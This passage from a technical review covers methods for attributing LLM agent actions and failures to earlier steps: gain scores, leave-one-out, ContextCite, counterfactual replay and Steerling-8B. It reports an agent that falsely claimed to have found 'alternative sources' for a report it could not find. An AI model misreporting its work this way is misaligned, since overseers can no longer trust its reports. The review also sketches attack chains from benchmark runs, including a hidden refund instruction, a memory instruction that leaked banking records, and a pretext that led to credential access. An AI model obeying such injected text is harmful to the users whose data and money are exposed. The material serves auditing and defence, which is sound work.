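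The correct answers are uncertain too. In Who&When, the experts were unsure of 15–30% of their own annotations before discussing them. Barke and colleagues re-examined one of these runs and chose a later step, because the system had recovered from the error that the original annotators marked. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes step labels as often ambiguous, since finding the decisive step may take substantial expertise.

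Following the definition of a decisive error, one could settle such cases by correcting the step, running the agent again and checking whether it succeeds. The Who&When experts instead made their judgements by reading the logs. Luo and colleagues list this experiment as future work for CoLFA, so its 46.2% measures agreement with the annotators, not how often correcting the chosen step would have made the run succeed.

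## Tracing an agent's action to an earlier step

Chaduvula and colleagues applied SHAP only to a six-number summary of each airline run. Attribution can also use the log itself as input, with each message, thought and tool result as a separate part and the agent's action as the output. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight runs, and *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested it on more than 1,300. On the larger set, the better of the two methods tested usually found the cause when it came immediately before the action, but both methods found earlier causes only about three times in ten.

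### Revealing the history one component at a time

Qian and colleagues split a run into components, $C_1, C_2, \dots$, each of which is one observation or one action. To explain the final action $a_T$, they show the model only the first $i$ components and calculate how likely it would be to write exactly that action:

$$\psi_i = \log p(a_T \mid C_1, \dots, C_i), \qquad g_i = \psi_i - \psi_{i-1}$$

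The gain $g_i$ is the component's score. A large positive gain means that the action became much more likely when the component appeared.

In one run, Llama 3.1 70B played a family financial assistant with instructions to be extremely frugal. It advised the user to look for something cheaper than an expensive gaming laptop, but the user bought the laptop and reported a month later that it had saved money and brought in $800 from freelance video editing. When the user asked about a $1,000 ergonomic chair, the assistant recommended it. The user's report about the laptop had the highest gain of any component, and the assistant's retrieval of that experience from memory also scored high. Qian and colleagues conclude that a single success drove the recommendation. This is a reasonable interpretation, but they didn't remove the report and check whether the assistant would then have advised against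 the chair.

The gains add up to the total change in log-probability after the first component. This method resembles SHAP, but it uses only the order in which the components arrived instead of averaging over all orders. If two components contain the same fact, the earlier one gets nearly all the credit. If the action requires two different facts, the component that supplies the later one gets most of the credit, because the action becomes likely only once both facts are present.

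The gain also mixes the topic of an action with the decision. Suppose the log-probabilities of two possible answers to the question about the chair were as follows:

| History shown to the model | "Buy the chair" | "Don't buy the chair" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frugal instructions | −60 | −55 | −5 |
| + report about the laptop | −56 | −58 | +2 |
| + question about the chair | −15 | −17 | +2 |

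For "Buy the chair", the question has a gain of 41 and the laptop report a gain of 4. The question's gain is higher because it makes any answer about chairs more likely, but the laptop report reversed the decision. The contrastive target that Tan and colleagues used for single tokens would show this, since the difference between the two answers changes by 7 with the report and not at all with the question. In the real run, the laptop report ranked first even without a contrast, but it may not in other runs.

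### Scoring the sentences

Once they have chosen a component with a high gain, Qian and colleagues score each of its sentences $s$ in two ways. Let $C$ be the history up to and including that component, and $C \setminus s$ the same history without the sentence:

$$\text{Drop}(s) = \log p(a_T \mid C) - \log p(a_T \mid C \setminus s)$$

$$\text{Hold}(s) = \log p(a_T \mid s) - \log p(a_T \mid C)$$

Drop is ordinary leave-one-out. Hold measures how well the sentence supports the action by itself. The final score is their sum, in which $\log p(a_T \mid C)$ cancels:

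$$\text{Drop}(s) + \text{Hold}(s) = \log p(a_T \mid s) - \log p(a_T \mid C \setminus s)$$

So the score compares the sentence alone with everything except the sentence, and never uses the full history up to that point. A single sentence without surrounding instructions or conversation is also a very unusual input for an agent.

In the laptop report, the sentence about the $800 scored highest, followed by the user's remark that buying good tools can save and make money.

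Qian and colleagues compared this method with leave-one-out, ContextCite (the version of LIME for generated text) and gradient saliency. Five annotators marked the sentences that had probably contributed to each action, and a sentence counted as correct only if all five had marked it. Hit@1 is the share of cases in which a method ranked a correct sentence first. Hit@3 and Hit@5 are the shares in which it ranked a correct sentence in the top three and top five.

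| Method | Hit@1 | Hit@3 | Hit@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop and Hold | 0.944 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.833 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| ContextCite | 0.833 | 0.944 | 0.944 |
| Saliency, completed cases only | 0.700 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The scores in the first three rows are consistent with 18 components from the eight runs, with 17 correct answers for Drop and Hold and 15 for each of the other two methods. A lead of two components is too small to show which method is best. Saliency's 0.700 is consistent with 7 correct answers out of 10, a smaller total because it ran out of memory on long cases. The paper doesn't give the other methods' scores on the cases saliency completed, so readers can't tell whether saliency did worse or was just tested on different components.

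This test measures plausibility, since the annotators judged which sentences looked important. Requiring all five annotators to agree makes the labels more consistent but also removes any sentence that influenced the model in a way people wouldn't expect. Even a random ranking gets a perfect Hit@5 on a component with five sentences or fewer.

The test also begins after the first stage has selected the component. Qian and colleagues write that their framework can precisely locate high-impact components, but these numbers measure only how well it ranks sentences inside them.

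Such scores could help check an agent's claims about its sources, as one of the other runs shows. An agent searched the web for a research report, failed to find it, claimed to have found "alternative sources", and wrote a training manual based on the report's findings. The component with the highest gain was the user's original request, which had described those findings in detail. This contradicts the agent's account of where its material came from.

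### Why gradients run out of memory

When a model only calculates a probability, the software can discard most of each layer's intermediate results as soon as the next layer has used them. Calculating a gradient requires a second, backward pass through the layers, which uses those results again.

Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each. For a run of 10,000 tokens, each head produces a table of 100 million attention weights. At two bytes per weight, the tables take up 12.8 gigabytes for one layer and about 1,000 gigabytes for all 80. A large GPU has roughly 100 gigabytes of memory or a bit more, and it also has to hold part of the model. The failed GAIA2 agent runs that Tan and colleagues studied averaged more than 10,000 tokens.

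Better software can avoid most of this extra memory use by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them, but that takes more time. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports that calculating gradients took more GPU memory than evaluating the same translation models, even with smaller batches. Running out of memory is therefore a practical obstacle to using saliency on long runs, as is the lack of access to closed models.

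### A benchmark of 1,351 runs

Chen and colleagues, at Huawei, tested the stage of finding the right component, which Qian and colleagues had not tested. They collected 1,351 runs from existing agent benchmarks. In 409 the agent carried out an ordinary task, in 532 it did something unsafe, and in 410 it refused to. Each run has one component labelled as the primary cause of the agent's action. They treat a tool call and its result as one component.

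In 1,349 of the runs, leave-one-out ranked the labelled cause first 53.7% of the time, and the step-by-step gain from Qian and colleagues did so 36.9% of the time. Leave-one-out removes one component of the full history at a time. It is closely related to LIME, but neither method is a saliency map, LIME or attention tracing.

Distance made a large difference:

| Action | Position of the labelled cause | Runs | Step by step, Hit@1 | Leave-one-out, Hit@1 |
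|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Immediately before | 117 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Ordinary | Further back | 292 | 0.469 | 0.120 |
| Unsafe | Immediately before | 189 | 0.413 | 0.852 |
| Unsafe | Further back | 342 | 0.301 | 0.368 |
| Refusal | Immediately before | 205 | 0.180 | 0.946 |
| Refusal | Further back | 204 | 0.127 | 0.446 |
| All | Immediately before | 511 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| All | Further back | 838 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

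The last two rows are weighted averages of the others. They show that leave-one-out did better than the step-by-step method only when the cause came immediately before the action. When the cause was further back, the two methods were about equally poor. Always choosing the preceding component would be right in 511 of the 1,349 runs (37.9%), slightly more often than the step-by-step method.

The perfect scores for ordinary actions aren't impressive, because those 117 histories contain only the system instructions and the user's request. Without these histories, leave-one-out's record on ordinary actions is very weak.

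Repetition probably explains part of the effect of distance. Suppose a tool result contains a customer's ZIP code, and the agent repeats it in a later message and then enters it in a form. The log-probability of that entry is −30 before the tool result, −9 after it and −4 after the message. Removing only the tool result, while keeping the message, lowers the log-probability from −4 to −5.

| Component | Step-by-step gain | Leave-one-out |
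|---|---|---|
| Tool result with the ZIP code | 21 | 1 |
| Agent's later message | 5 | 5 |

Leave-one-out ranks the message first, because the message still contains the ZIP code when the tool result is removed. The step-by-step method gives most of the credit to the tool result, where the information first appeared. This is the problem of mediated influence again, with tool calls and messages in place of reasoning steps. The more components there are between a cause and an action, the more chances the agent has to repeat what it learned.

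Repetition is probably not the whole explanation, because it should give the step-by-step method a clear advantage for distant causes. The method had that advantage for ordinary actions but not for unsafe ones, and it did much worse for refusals. When it missed the cause of a refusal, it often ranked that cause second. Only 15.4% of the causes came first, but the average reciprocal rank over all refusals was 0.505 (the reciprocal rank is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, and so on). Some other component evidently had a larger gain, but the paper doesn't identify it.

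The labels also add uncertainty. A language model produced them, a program checked their format, and a language model reviewed their meaning. Chen and colleagues mention human review in their list of contributions, but their description of the procedure doesn't include it. They acknowledge that some runs have other plausible explanations. A low score may therefore mean that the method and the labelling model picked different components as the main one when several were relevant.

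### Recovering a chain of causes

Some unsafe actions have more than one cause. In one run, an instruction in the agent's persistent memory led it to make a series of tool calls that disclosed banking records. Chen and colleagues call such a series an execution chain. In another run, several messages built up a pretext before the user made the request that led the agent to access credentials. The earlier messages form an attack chain.

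The test measures what share of a chain a method places among its top three components:

| Source of the runs | Chain | Runs | Step by step | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Attack | 30 | 0.000 | 0.233 |
| AgentDojo | Execution | 94 | 0.420 | 0.804 |
| Agent3Sigma Stage | Attack | 85 | 0.469 | 0.214 |
| Agent3Sigma Stage | Execution | 70 | 0.261 | 0.635 |
| Agent3Sigma Canary | Attack | 12 | 0.625 | 0.292 |
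| Agent3Sigma Canary | Execution | 50 | 0.660 | 0.897 |

A chain is harder to recover than a single cause because every link has to rank high. The primary cause, which doesn't count as part of the chain, can also take one of the top three places. The links can substitute for one another, so leave-one-out may give each of them a low score, as it does with repeated facts.

Across the three sources, leave-one-out found 77% of the execution chains but 23% of the attack chains. This fits its tendency to pick recent components, since execution chains lie close to the action and attack chains further back. The step-by-step method did better on attack chains, finding 37%, although it found none in AgentDojo. It found 42% of AgentDojo's execution chains, which is no better than guessing. Unsafe runs there have a median of eight components, so three random picks from the seven before the action would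 find about 43% of a chain.

In Chen and colleagues' results on the Canary runs, leave-one-out had an average precision of 0.783 for execution chains and an average reciprocal rank of 0.534 for the primary cause. For execution chains, these results don't support their claim that chains were consistently harder than primary causes. The main difficulty seems to be tracing back to the start of an attack.

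### Saliency and ContextCite on agent runs

In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) tested saliency and a version of LIME on agents. They argue that one action can have several correct attributions. For example, when an airline agent cancels a reservation, the decision to cancel comes from the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, while the reservation number comes from the customer's first message. Their benchmark therefore attaches a question to each action, such as which policy allowed it or where one of its values came from.

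The main test had 1,041 questions about runs by GPT-4.1. Since that model is closed, Liu and colleagues gave its logs to three small open models and calculated the scores there. These are the average reciprocal ranks of the correct source:

| Method | Qwen3.5 2B | Granite 3.3 2B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.537 | 0.493 | 0.496 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.564 | 0.448 | 0.460 |
| Step-by-step gain | 0.438 | 0.234 | 0.307 |
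| Gradient saliency, summed over each step | 0.409 | 0.477 | 0.448 |
| The same, corrected for length | 0.370 | 0.551 | 0.572 |
| Gradient of a contrast taken from the question | 0.501 | 0.660 | 0.663 |
| Full method, which adds word similarity to the question | 0.571 | 0.694 | 0.668 |

Plain saliency was clearly worse than leave-one-out on the Qwen model and about level with it on the other two. The length correction divides each step's total by the square root of its number of tokens, so that long tool results don't score higher just because they are long. Changing the target improved the Qwen results more. Liu and colleagues replaced the action's log-probability with the model's preference for the actual action over an alternative without the detail in question, such as one that doesn't specify a reservation number.

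The comparison favours the paper's method, because the other methods weren't given the question. Leave-one-out gives the same ranking for "Which policy allowed this?" and "Where did this number come from?", so if the answers differ, it must be wrong about at least one. The results still show that saliency can be somewhat useful on agent runs, and that a vague target accounts for part of its poor performance.

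On the Granite model, the step-by-step method ranked the correct source first for only 0.1% of questions but in the top three for 42%. The most likely explanation is that the first component usually ranked first, because it takes the model from an empty context to a real one and so may cause a large jump whatever it contains. Qian and colleagues define the gain only from the second component onwards, which would avoid this.

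Saliency takes less computing time. The full method requires two forward passes and one backward pass, compared with about 41 forward passes for leave-one-out and 64 for ContextCite. It took 2 to 3 seconds per question, while leave-one-out took 10 to 13.

Liu and colleagues combined the three small models, using a slightly larger one to settle disagreements. The combined system still has trouble distinguishing a value's origin from a later mention. In 73% of its wrong answers about where a value came from, it chose a later mention. In one case, a customer's ZIP code first appeared in a tool result at step 12, but the system chose step 17, where the agent reused it.

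These scores measure how well a method finds the source of information in the log, which ContextCite calls corroborative attribution. They don't show what caused GPT-4.1's actions. The difference is clear in a further test on runs by a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, where some other models found the labelled sources better than the Qwen model that had taken the actions. Liu and colleagues say explicitly that they trace the visible history, not the acting model's internal computation. A language model wrote their labels and people checked them, questioning 17.6% before settling on an answer.

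### Running the agent again

All the methods so far calculate how likely the original action would be after a change to the history. Counterfactual replay is a stronger test because it changes one step and lets the agent continue from there. In the shopping case, someone could remove the report about the laptop, ask about the chair 20 times, and count how often the agent still recommends it.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes software that does this. It can replace an action, a tool result, part of the history or the model itself, or simply ask the same model to make the same decision again. It then runs the agent forward several times and reports the share of runs that fail, with a confidence interval. For a run that failed, the effect of step $k$ is

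$$e_k = 1 - P(\text{failure} \mid \text{steps before } k \text{ kept, step } k \text{ drawn again})$$

Suppose a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. Suppose also that the agent would choose wrongly 60% of the time if it made the decision again, and that no other step itself affects whether it issues the refund. Rerunning the decision then lowers the chance of a wrong refund from 100% to 60%, an effect of 0.4. Rerunning the lookup also gives 0.4, because every later step, including the decision, is rerun too. Rerunning the tool call gives 0, because the agent has already decided. Shah therefore blames the latest step whose effect is clearly above zero, which here is the decision.

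This rule picks only one step, so it fails when two steps cause a failure together. Shah tested such a case on a small artificial model in which the outcome is bad only if both steps go wrong, and each step goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so its effect is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. Redrawing only the second has an effect of 0.70. These effects add up to 1.61, but the total effect to be shared is only 0.91. SHAP's rule for sharing credit splits the 0.91 equally, giving each step 0.455. The software's estimates were close, at 0.44 and 0.45.

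Shah checked the method only on artificial models like this one, where the right answer is known in advance. The demonstrations use simulated tools, because replaying a real run could send an email or issue a refund a second time.

### Luck, and effects that come later

An agent rerun with a corrected step may succeed for reasons unrelated to the correction. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model propose several corrections to a step, re-executes everything after it, and counts the step as responsible if any of the corrections leads to success. Suppose an agent succeeds on 10% of reruns with no correction. If it were rerun with five useless corrections, at least one rerun would succeed 41% of the time, and the method would count the step as responsible.

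*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) controls for this with a placebo. It restores the run to the chosen step and lets the agent continue five times after the corrected action and five times after its original action (the placebo). The score is the difference between the two success rates. The test used 62 failed runs in a simulated back office of an online shop, chosen so that the agents rarely recovered by themselves. Corrections from the best of 13 recent models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points more than the placebo.

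When Canale and Soulis forced a strong model to correct the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points. They contrast this with benchmarks that rely on labels, where always naming the last step is right 67–96% of the time. A preference for recent steps can therefore look much better against labels than in a replay. But Canale and Soulis point out that a successful correction doesn't have to be at the original mistake, because an agent can sometimes repair an early error later.

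Replay can also reveal the influence of a sentence or document that seems unimportant when read alone. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. Its first search returns a passage that names Linda Lingle but doesn't give her party. Without that passage, the agent wouldn't know whom to search for next.

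Researchers deleted each document that a 7-billion-parameter agent had read, one at a time, and reran the rest of the search after each deletion. Across 23,322 such observations, a document's usefulness by itself was almost uncorrelated (−0.026) with its effect on the rest of the search. About 36% of the documents looked useless alone but helped the agent. Some of these effects may be chance, since even a small change to the context can change what an agent does next. Still, the result suggests that measures like Hold, which also judge a piece of text in isolation, may miss its effect on later steps.

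### Restoring the exact situation

A replay is informative only if the agent restarts from the situation it was actually in. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this with saved states whose contents matched by digital fingerprint. A fixed script replaced the language model, and the simulated tools failed at random. When the tools failed 5% of the time, the restored run differed from the original in 9 of 24 cases; at 20%, it differed in 20 of 24.

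The saved states had left out the position of the random-number generator, so the tools failed at different moments. Restoring this position removed every difference. Comparing restored copies with each other wouldn't have revealed the problem, because they all matched. None of the differences changed the final result, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure how they would affect a real agent. They recommend that researchers always compare a restored run with the original before changing anything, and found no earlier replay method that reports this comparison.

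Changing an agent's history can also make it contradict the agent's environment. If a booking agent cancels the wrong flight and a researcher deletes the cancellation from its log, the airline's database will still show the flight as cancelled, so the agent faces a situation that could never have arisen. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the researcher has to restart the agent from a point before the cancellation or correct both the log and the database.

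Once two runs of an agent diverge, their later steps are hard to compare. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes a web agent that had to continue without the action it had originally chosen. At the next step, it picked the same action as in the original run only 28% of the time, and the pages it saw in the two runs shared about half their words. Researchers can still compare how such runs end.

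Replay also takes a lot of computation. The median run in the GPT-4.1 logs that Liu and colleagues used has 23 steps, so five continuations and five placebos per step would take 230 partial runs. Attribution could reduce this by narrowing down which steps to replay. Liu and colleagues' attribution method placed the labelled source among its top three steps for 71–77% of questions. Replaying only those three would take 30 partial runs but would miss the source about a quarter of the time.

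## A language model trained to support input attribution

Developers train most language models only to predict text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that this makes attribution methods unreliable, because no method can guarantee a correct measurement of what removing a word does if the model never learned what a missing word means. They work at Guide Labs, which built the 8-billion-parameter model Steerling-8B to support attribution from the start. Its training makes a missing word a familiar input, but their paper contains no test of whether its input attributions are more faithful than those from saliency maps or LIME.

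### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues define the attribution of a token as the drop in the output's logit when a baseline that represents absence replaces the token:

$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(x) - \ell_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $\ell_y(x)$ is the logit of output token $y$ for the full input, and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input with token $i$ replaced. This is leave-one-out, except that the token is replaced instead of deleted.

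They call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions. Agreement means that the scores predict what happens when someone changes the input:

$$|\Delta\ell_y - \hat\Delta\ell_y| \le \xi$$

where $\Delta\ell_y$ is the actual change in the logit, $\hat\Delta\ell_y$ is the change the scores predict, and $\xi$ is the largest acceptable error. Validity means that the model's training included inputs altered in the same way.

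On this account, gradients fail on agreement because they measure how the output responds to a tiny change in the input, while users care about what happens when part of the input is removed. The two measurements would match if the model were nearly linear, but ordinary training doesn't encourage that. Perturbation methods such as SHAP do measure removal, but they fail on validity because they replace the removed part with zeros or random words, which produces inputs unlike those the model was trained on.

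Madsen and colleagues accept that any of these methods can give correct answers, but they argue that ordinary training doesn't guarantee them. A method without a guarantee can still work well, as ContextCite did at finding injected instructions.

### Training on text with gaps

Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model. During training, software hides a random share of the tokens behind a special mask token, and the model learns to restore them. The loss is

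$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} -\log p(x_i \mid x_t)\right]$$

where $x_t$ is the text with gaps, $M$ is the set of hidden positions, and $x_i$ is the original token at position $i$. To write, the model starts with a block of 64 masks, fills in the position it is most confident about, and repeats until the block is full. A later word in the block can therefore influence an earlier one.

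The model thus learns to treat the mask as a word it doesn't know. Ordinary next-token training has no equivalent.

Instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to answer requests, could make gaps in the prompt unfamiliar again. LLaDA, an earlier diffusion model whose recipe Guide Labs adapted, masks only the answer at this stage. Steerling's developers mask the prompt as well. For each conversation they draw a masking rate $t$ between 0 and 1 and hide each token with that probability. The chance that exactly $k$ of a prompt's $n$ tokens are missing is then

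$$\int_0^1 \binom{n}{k} t^k (1-t)^{n-k}\, dt = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

for every $k$. A 20-token prompt appears with exactly one token missing as often as it appears complete, once in 21 times on average. Masking a single token therefore clearly meets the validity condition.

Suppose someone wants to know which words in "The capital of France is" make the model write "Paris". With invented logits and a blank for the mask, the calculation looks like this:

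| Prompt | Logit of "Paris" | Score of the masked word |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | 9 | |
| ___ capital of France is | 9 | 0 |
| The ___ of France is | 6 | 3 |
| The capital of ___ is | 2 | 7 |

With "France" masked, the sentence is about the capital of an unknown place, so the drop of 7 in the logit measures the loss of the country's name. Deleting "France" would leave "The capital of is", and the change in the logit would partly reflect the broken grammar.

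To check agreement, one can mask "capital" and "France" together. The scores predict a drop of 10, to −1. If the logit falls to 0, the prediction is off by 1, which is acceptable only if the tolerance $\xi$ is at least 1.

### The score that Steerling calculates

Steerling computes its attributions with Integrated Gradients, using the mask's embedding as the baseline instead of an all-zero one. Madsen and colleagues list Integrated Gradients among the gradient methods that ordinary training doesn't make reliable. Only the two ends of the path from mask to word are within the model's training distribution, although they write that the new baseline keeps the whole path there. In training, the model receives either the mask or the word, never an embedding 30% of the way between them.

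The formula also does not specify whether the other prompt tokens move along the path at the same time. If only one token moves, its score approximates the drop from masking it, which one extra run of the model would give directly. If all the tokens move together, as is usual, their scores approximately add up to the difference in output between the full prompt and a completely masked one, but a token's score can differ from the drop caused by masking that token alone.

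Redundancy shows the difference. Suppose a prompt mentions both France and the Eiffel Tower, and either clue is enough for "Paris". The logit stays at 9 if one clue is masked and falls to 2 if both are:

| Masked clue | Actual drop | Drop predicted by masking one at a time | Drop predicted by Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Eiffel Tower | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Both | 7 | 0 | 7 |

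One score per clue can't fit all three rows, as with the figure that appears twice in a report. Validity holds in every row because the model has trained on all three kinds of gap, but masked training doesn't remove the error that comes from giving each clue a single score.

### The concept layer

Masked training supports attribution to the prompt. Steerling also has a concept layer, which breaks down the vector $h$ that the network produces just before it chooses a token:

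$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon, \qquad \ell_y = W_y \cdot \hat k + W_y \cdot \hat u + W_y \cdot \varepsilon$$

The vector $\hat k$ is a weighted sum of directions for 33,732 named concepts, $\hat u$ is a similar sum for 101,196 concepts that the model learned without names, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. $W_y$ holds the output weights for token $y$. The final version uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts per token. Because the last step is linear, the logit is exactly the sum of the contributions from each concept and the remainder. A logit of 9 for "Paris" might consist of 5 from named concepts, 3 from unnamed ones and 1 from the remainder.

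The sum would be exact even with a useless list of concepts, because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. The share of the logit's total size that comes from concepts is more informative, and it averages 89% in the instruction-tuned model. But this share includes the unnamed concepts. In the "Paris" example it would also be 89%, although named concepts supply only 56%.

*Steerling-8B*, a post on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the LessWrong forum, raises the further objection that training the concepts to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. Guide Labs' steering tests partly answer this. When Madsen and colleagues added a concept's direction to the internal vectors of the model, which had not yet been instruction-tuned, a language-model judge rated the concept's presence in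 the text at 1.25 out of 2 on average, compared with 0.03 in an earlier test without steering. So the directions can change what the model writes. But the tests don't show that a concept's score correctly measures its role in an ordinary answer, or that the concept's name describes everything it encodes. The paper gives the example of a "sports" concept that contains hidden information about gender.

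Even a perfect breakdown of $h$ would describe only the last step. It wouldn't show which words in the prompt activated the concepts.

### Evidence for the attributions

Guide Labs released Steerling-8B in February and said that the model could trace any token it generates to its prompt, to human-understandable concepts and to its training data (*Steerling-8B*, 2026). The company now offers Steerling through a platform called Clarity. In *Introducing Clarity*, Plant and Guo (2026) contrast Steerling with models that are black boxes or have interpretability "bolted on post-hoc". Guide Labs therefore has a commercial interest in the argument that explaining ordinary models doesn't work.

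The paper's only evidence for input attribution is one illustration, which shows a prompt shaded by score next to the top concepts and the most similar training passages for the same piece of output. Madsen and colleagues don't report what happens when the highest-scoring tokens are masked. They also don't compare the scores with random scores, plain saliency or LIME, either on Steerling or on an ordinary model.

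Madsen and colleagues tested the training-data search on 1,000 passages taken from its index, and the system returned the passage itself among its top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that compressing the index did little damage. They say explicitly that they measure similarity, not causation, so the result isn't evidence that the retrieved passages caused an output.

The best quantitative support comes from *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023), an earlier study with the same first author. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar fine-tuned RoBERTa, a much smaller model, on 16 classification datasets, leaving half of each training batch intact and masking the other half at random rates from 0 to 100%. They then compared nine attribution methods by masking the highest-ranked tokens step by step, recalculating the scores each time, and checking whether accuracy fell faster than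 with random masking.

After this training, methods that score tokens by masking them became consistently more faithful, and some gradient methods improved too. The masking methods were generally more faithful than the gradient methods. These results support the idea behind Steerling, but they come from classifiers that return one label. The choice of Integrated Gradients is somewhat surprising, since masking did better in the earlier study. The reason may be the amount of computation, because masking takes one run per prompt token.

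The approach may not require a diffusion model. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar note that in 2021 Vafa and colleagues applied a similar idea to models that write from left to right. Madsen and colleagues expect training with gaps from the start to work better than adding them during fine-tuning, but they didn't compare the two for input attribution.

### Capability and scale

Guide Labs compared Steerling with open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Before instruction tuning, Steerling averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, and the six other models averaged 57.8, a gap of about 11% (the paper puts it at roughly 10%). Five of those models also appear in the comparison after instruction tuning:

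| Version | Steerling-8B | Average of the same five models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning, seven benchmarks | 51.6 | 57.3 | 10% |
| After instruction tuning, six benchmarks | 33.6 | 45.4 | 26% |

The two rows use different benchmarks, which may explain some of the increase. Still, 10% underestimates the gap for the version people would use as a chatbot. Neither gap measures only the performance lost to interpretability, because the models also differ in training data and compute.

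Some of the loss came from too much masking. During the main training run, Guide Labs gradually raised the average masking rate from 20% to 80%, and the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by about a quarter from its peak. Training on a further 150 billion tokens, with masking rates spread evenly and more mathematics and code in the data, raised the score from 29.8% to 46.4%.

To isolate the concept layer's effect on performance, Madsen and colleagues trained many smaller models with and without it. They conclude that the layer shifts the relationship between compute and performance by a small, fixed amount, so the performance penalty doesn't grow with scale. The smaller models with the layer cover a 31-fold range of compute, and Steerling used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of them. The fitted curve predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, fairly close to the actual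 2.72. But they didn't train an 8-billion-parameter model without the layer on the same data, so the size of the penalty at that scale is an extrapolation.

They also report that interpretability improves with scale. For example, larger models detected the labelled concepts better, and more of each prediction came from the concept layer. All four measures concern concepts, and none tests whether attributions to the prompt improve with scale.

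Input attribution depends on masked training, but the comparison also doesn't show how much this training worsens performance, because both versions of the diffusion model use it. The paper reports losses for left-to-right models, but these are exact, while the diffusion losses are estimates of a bound, so the two can't be compared directly.

### Equally accurate models with different explanations

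Madsen and colleagues also point out that even perfectly faithful attributions can contradict each other when they come from different models. Suppose every urgent message in a company's training data contains both "outage" and "immediately". One model learns to rely on "outage", another on "immediately", and they are equally accurate on similar messages. Masking "outage" lowers the first model's score by 4 and leaves the second model's unchanged. The attributions disagree about whether "outage" matters, but each is correct for its own model. Madsen and colleagues cite work by Brunet and colleagues in which scores for the same feature had opposite signs in models with nearly identical accuracy.

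This approach fixes the form of the explanation before training. Every model trained this way uses the same named concepts, the same mask to represent absence and the same sum. This makes explanations from two training runs easier to compare, but the explanations may still differ.

Masked training might help more directly. The first model makes mistakes when "outage" is hidden and only "immediately" remains, so training should push it to use both words. Madsen and colleagues didn't compare attributions from separately trained copies of Steerling to test this.

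The problem matters less to someone investigating why a deployed model flagged a particular message, because they only need an explanation of that model. But people can't rely on a single model's attributions to learn what makes messages urgent, or to write a rule that will still hold after the model is retrained.

### Reasoning and tool use

The paper doesn't test attribution on long reasoning traces or agents. Guide Labs used a version of its instruction data without tool calls. The training sequences were 4,096 tokens long, about a third of the average length of the failed GAIA2 agent runs that Tan and colleagues studied. Madsen and colleagues suggest, as a future possibility, using concepts to monitor and correct agents during a run.

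A familiar mask wouldn't solve the problem of mediated influence. In the cinema example, the model would still have to write its reasoning again with the ticket price masked.

Masked training could even make some important words harder to detect, because the model practises working out hidden words from their surroundings.

Masked tokens also reveal that something is there. If an agent's search returned 50 tokens, masking them all still lets the model detect that the search returned a result of that length. To find out what the agent would have done if the search had found nothing, one has to replace the result with an empty one and rerun the agent from that point.
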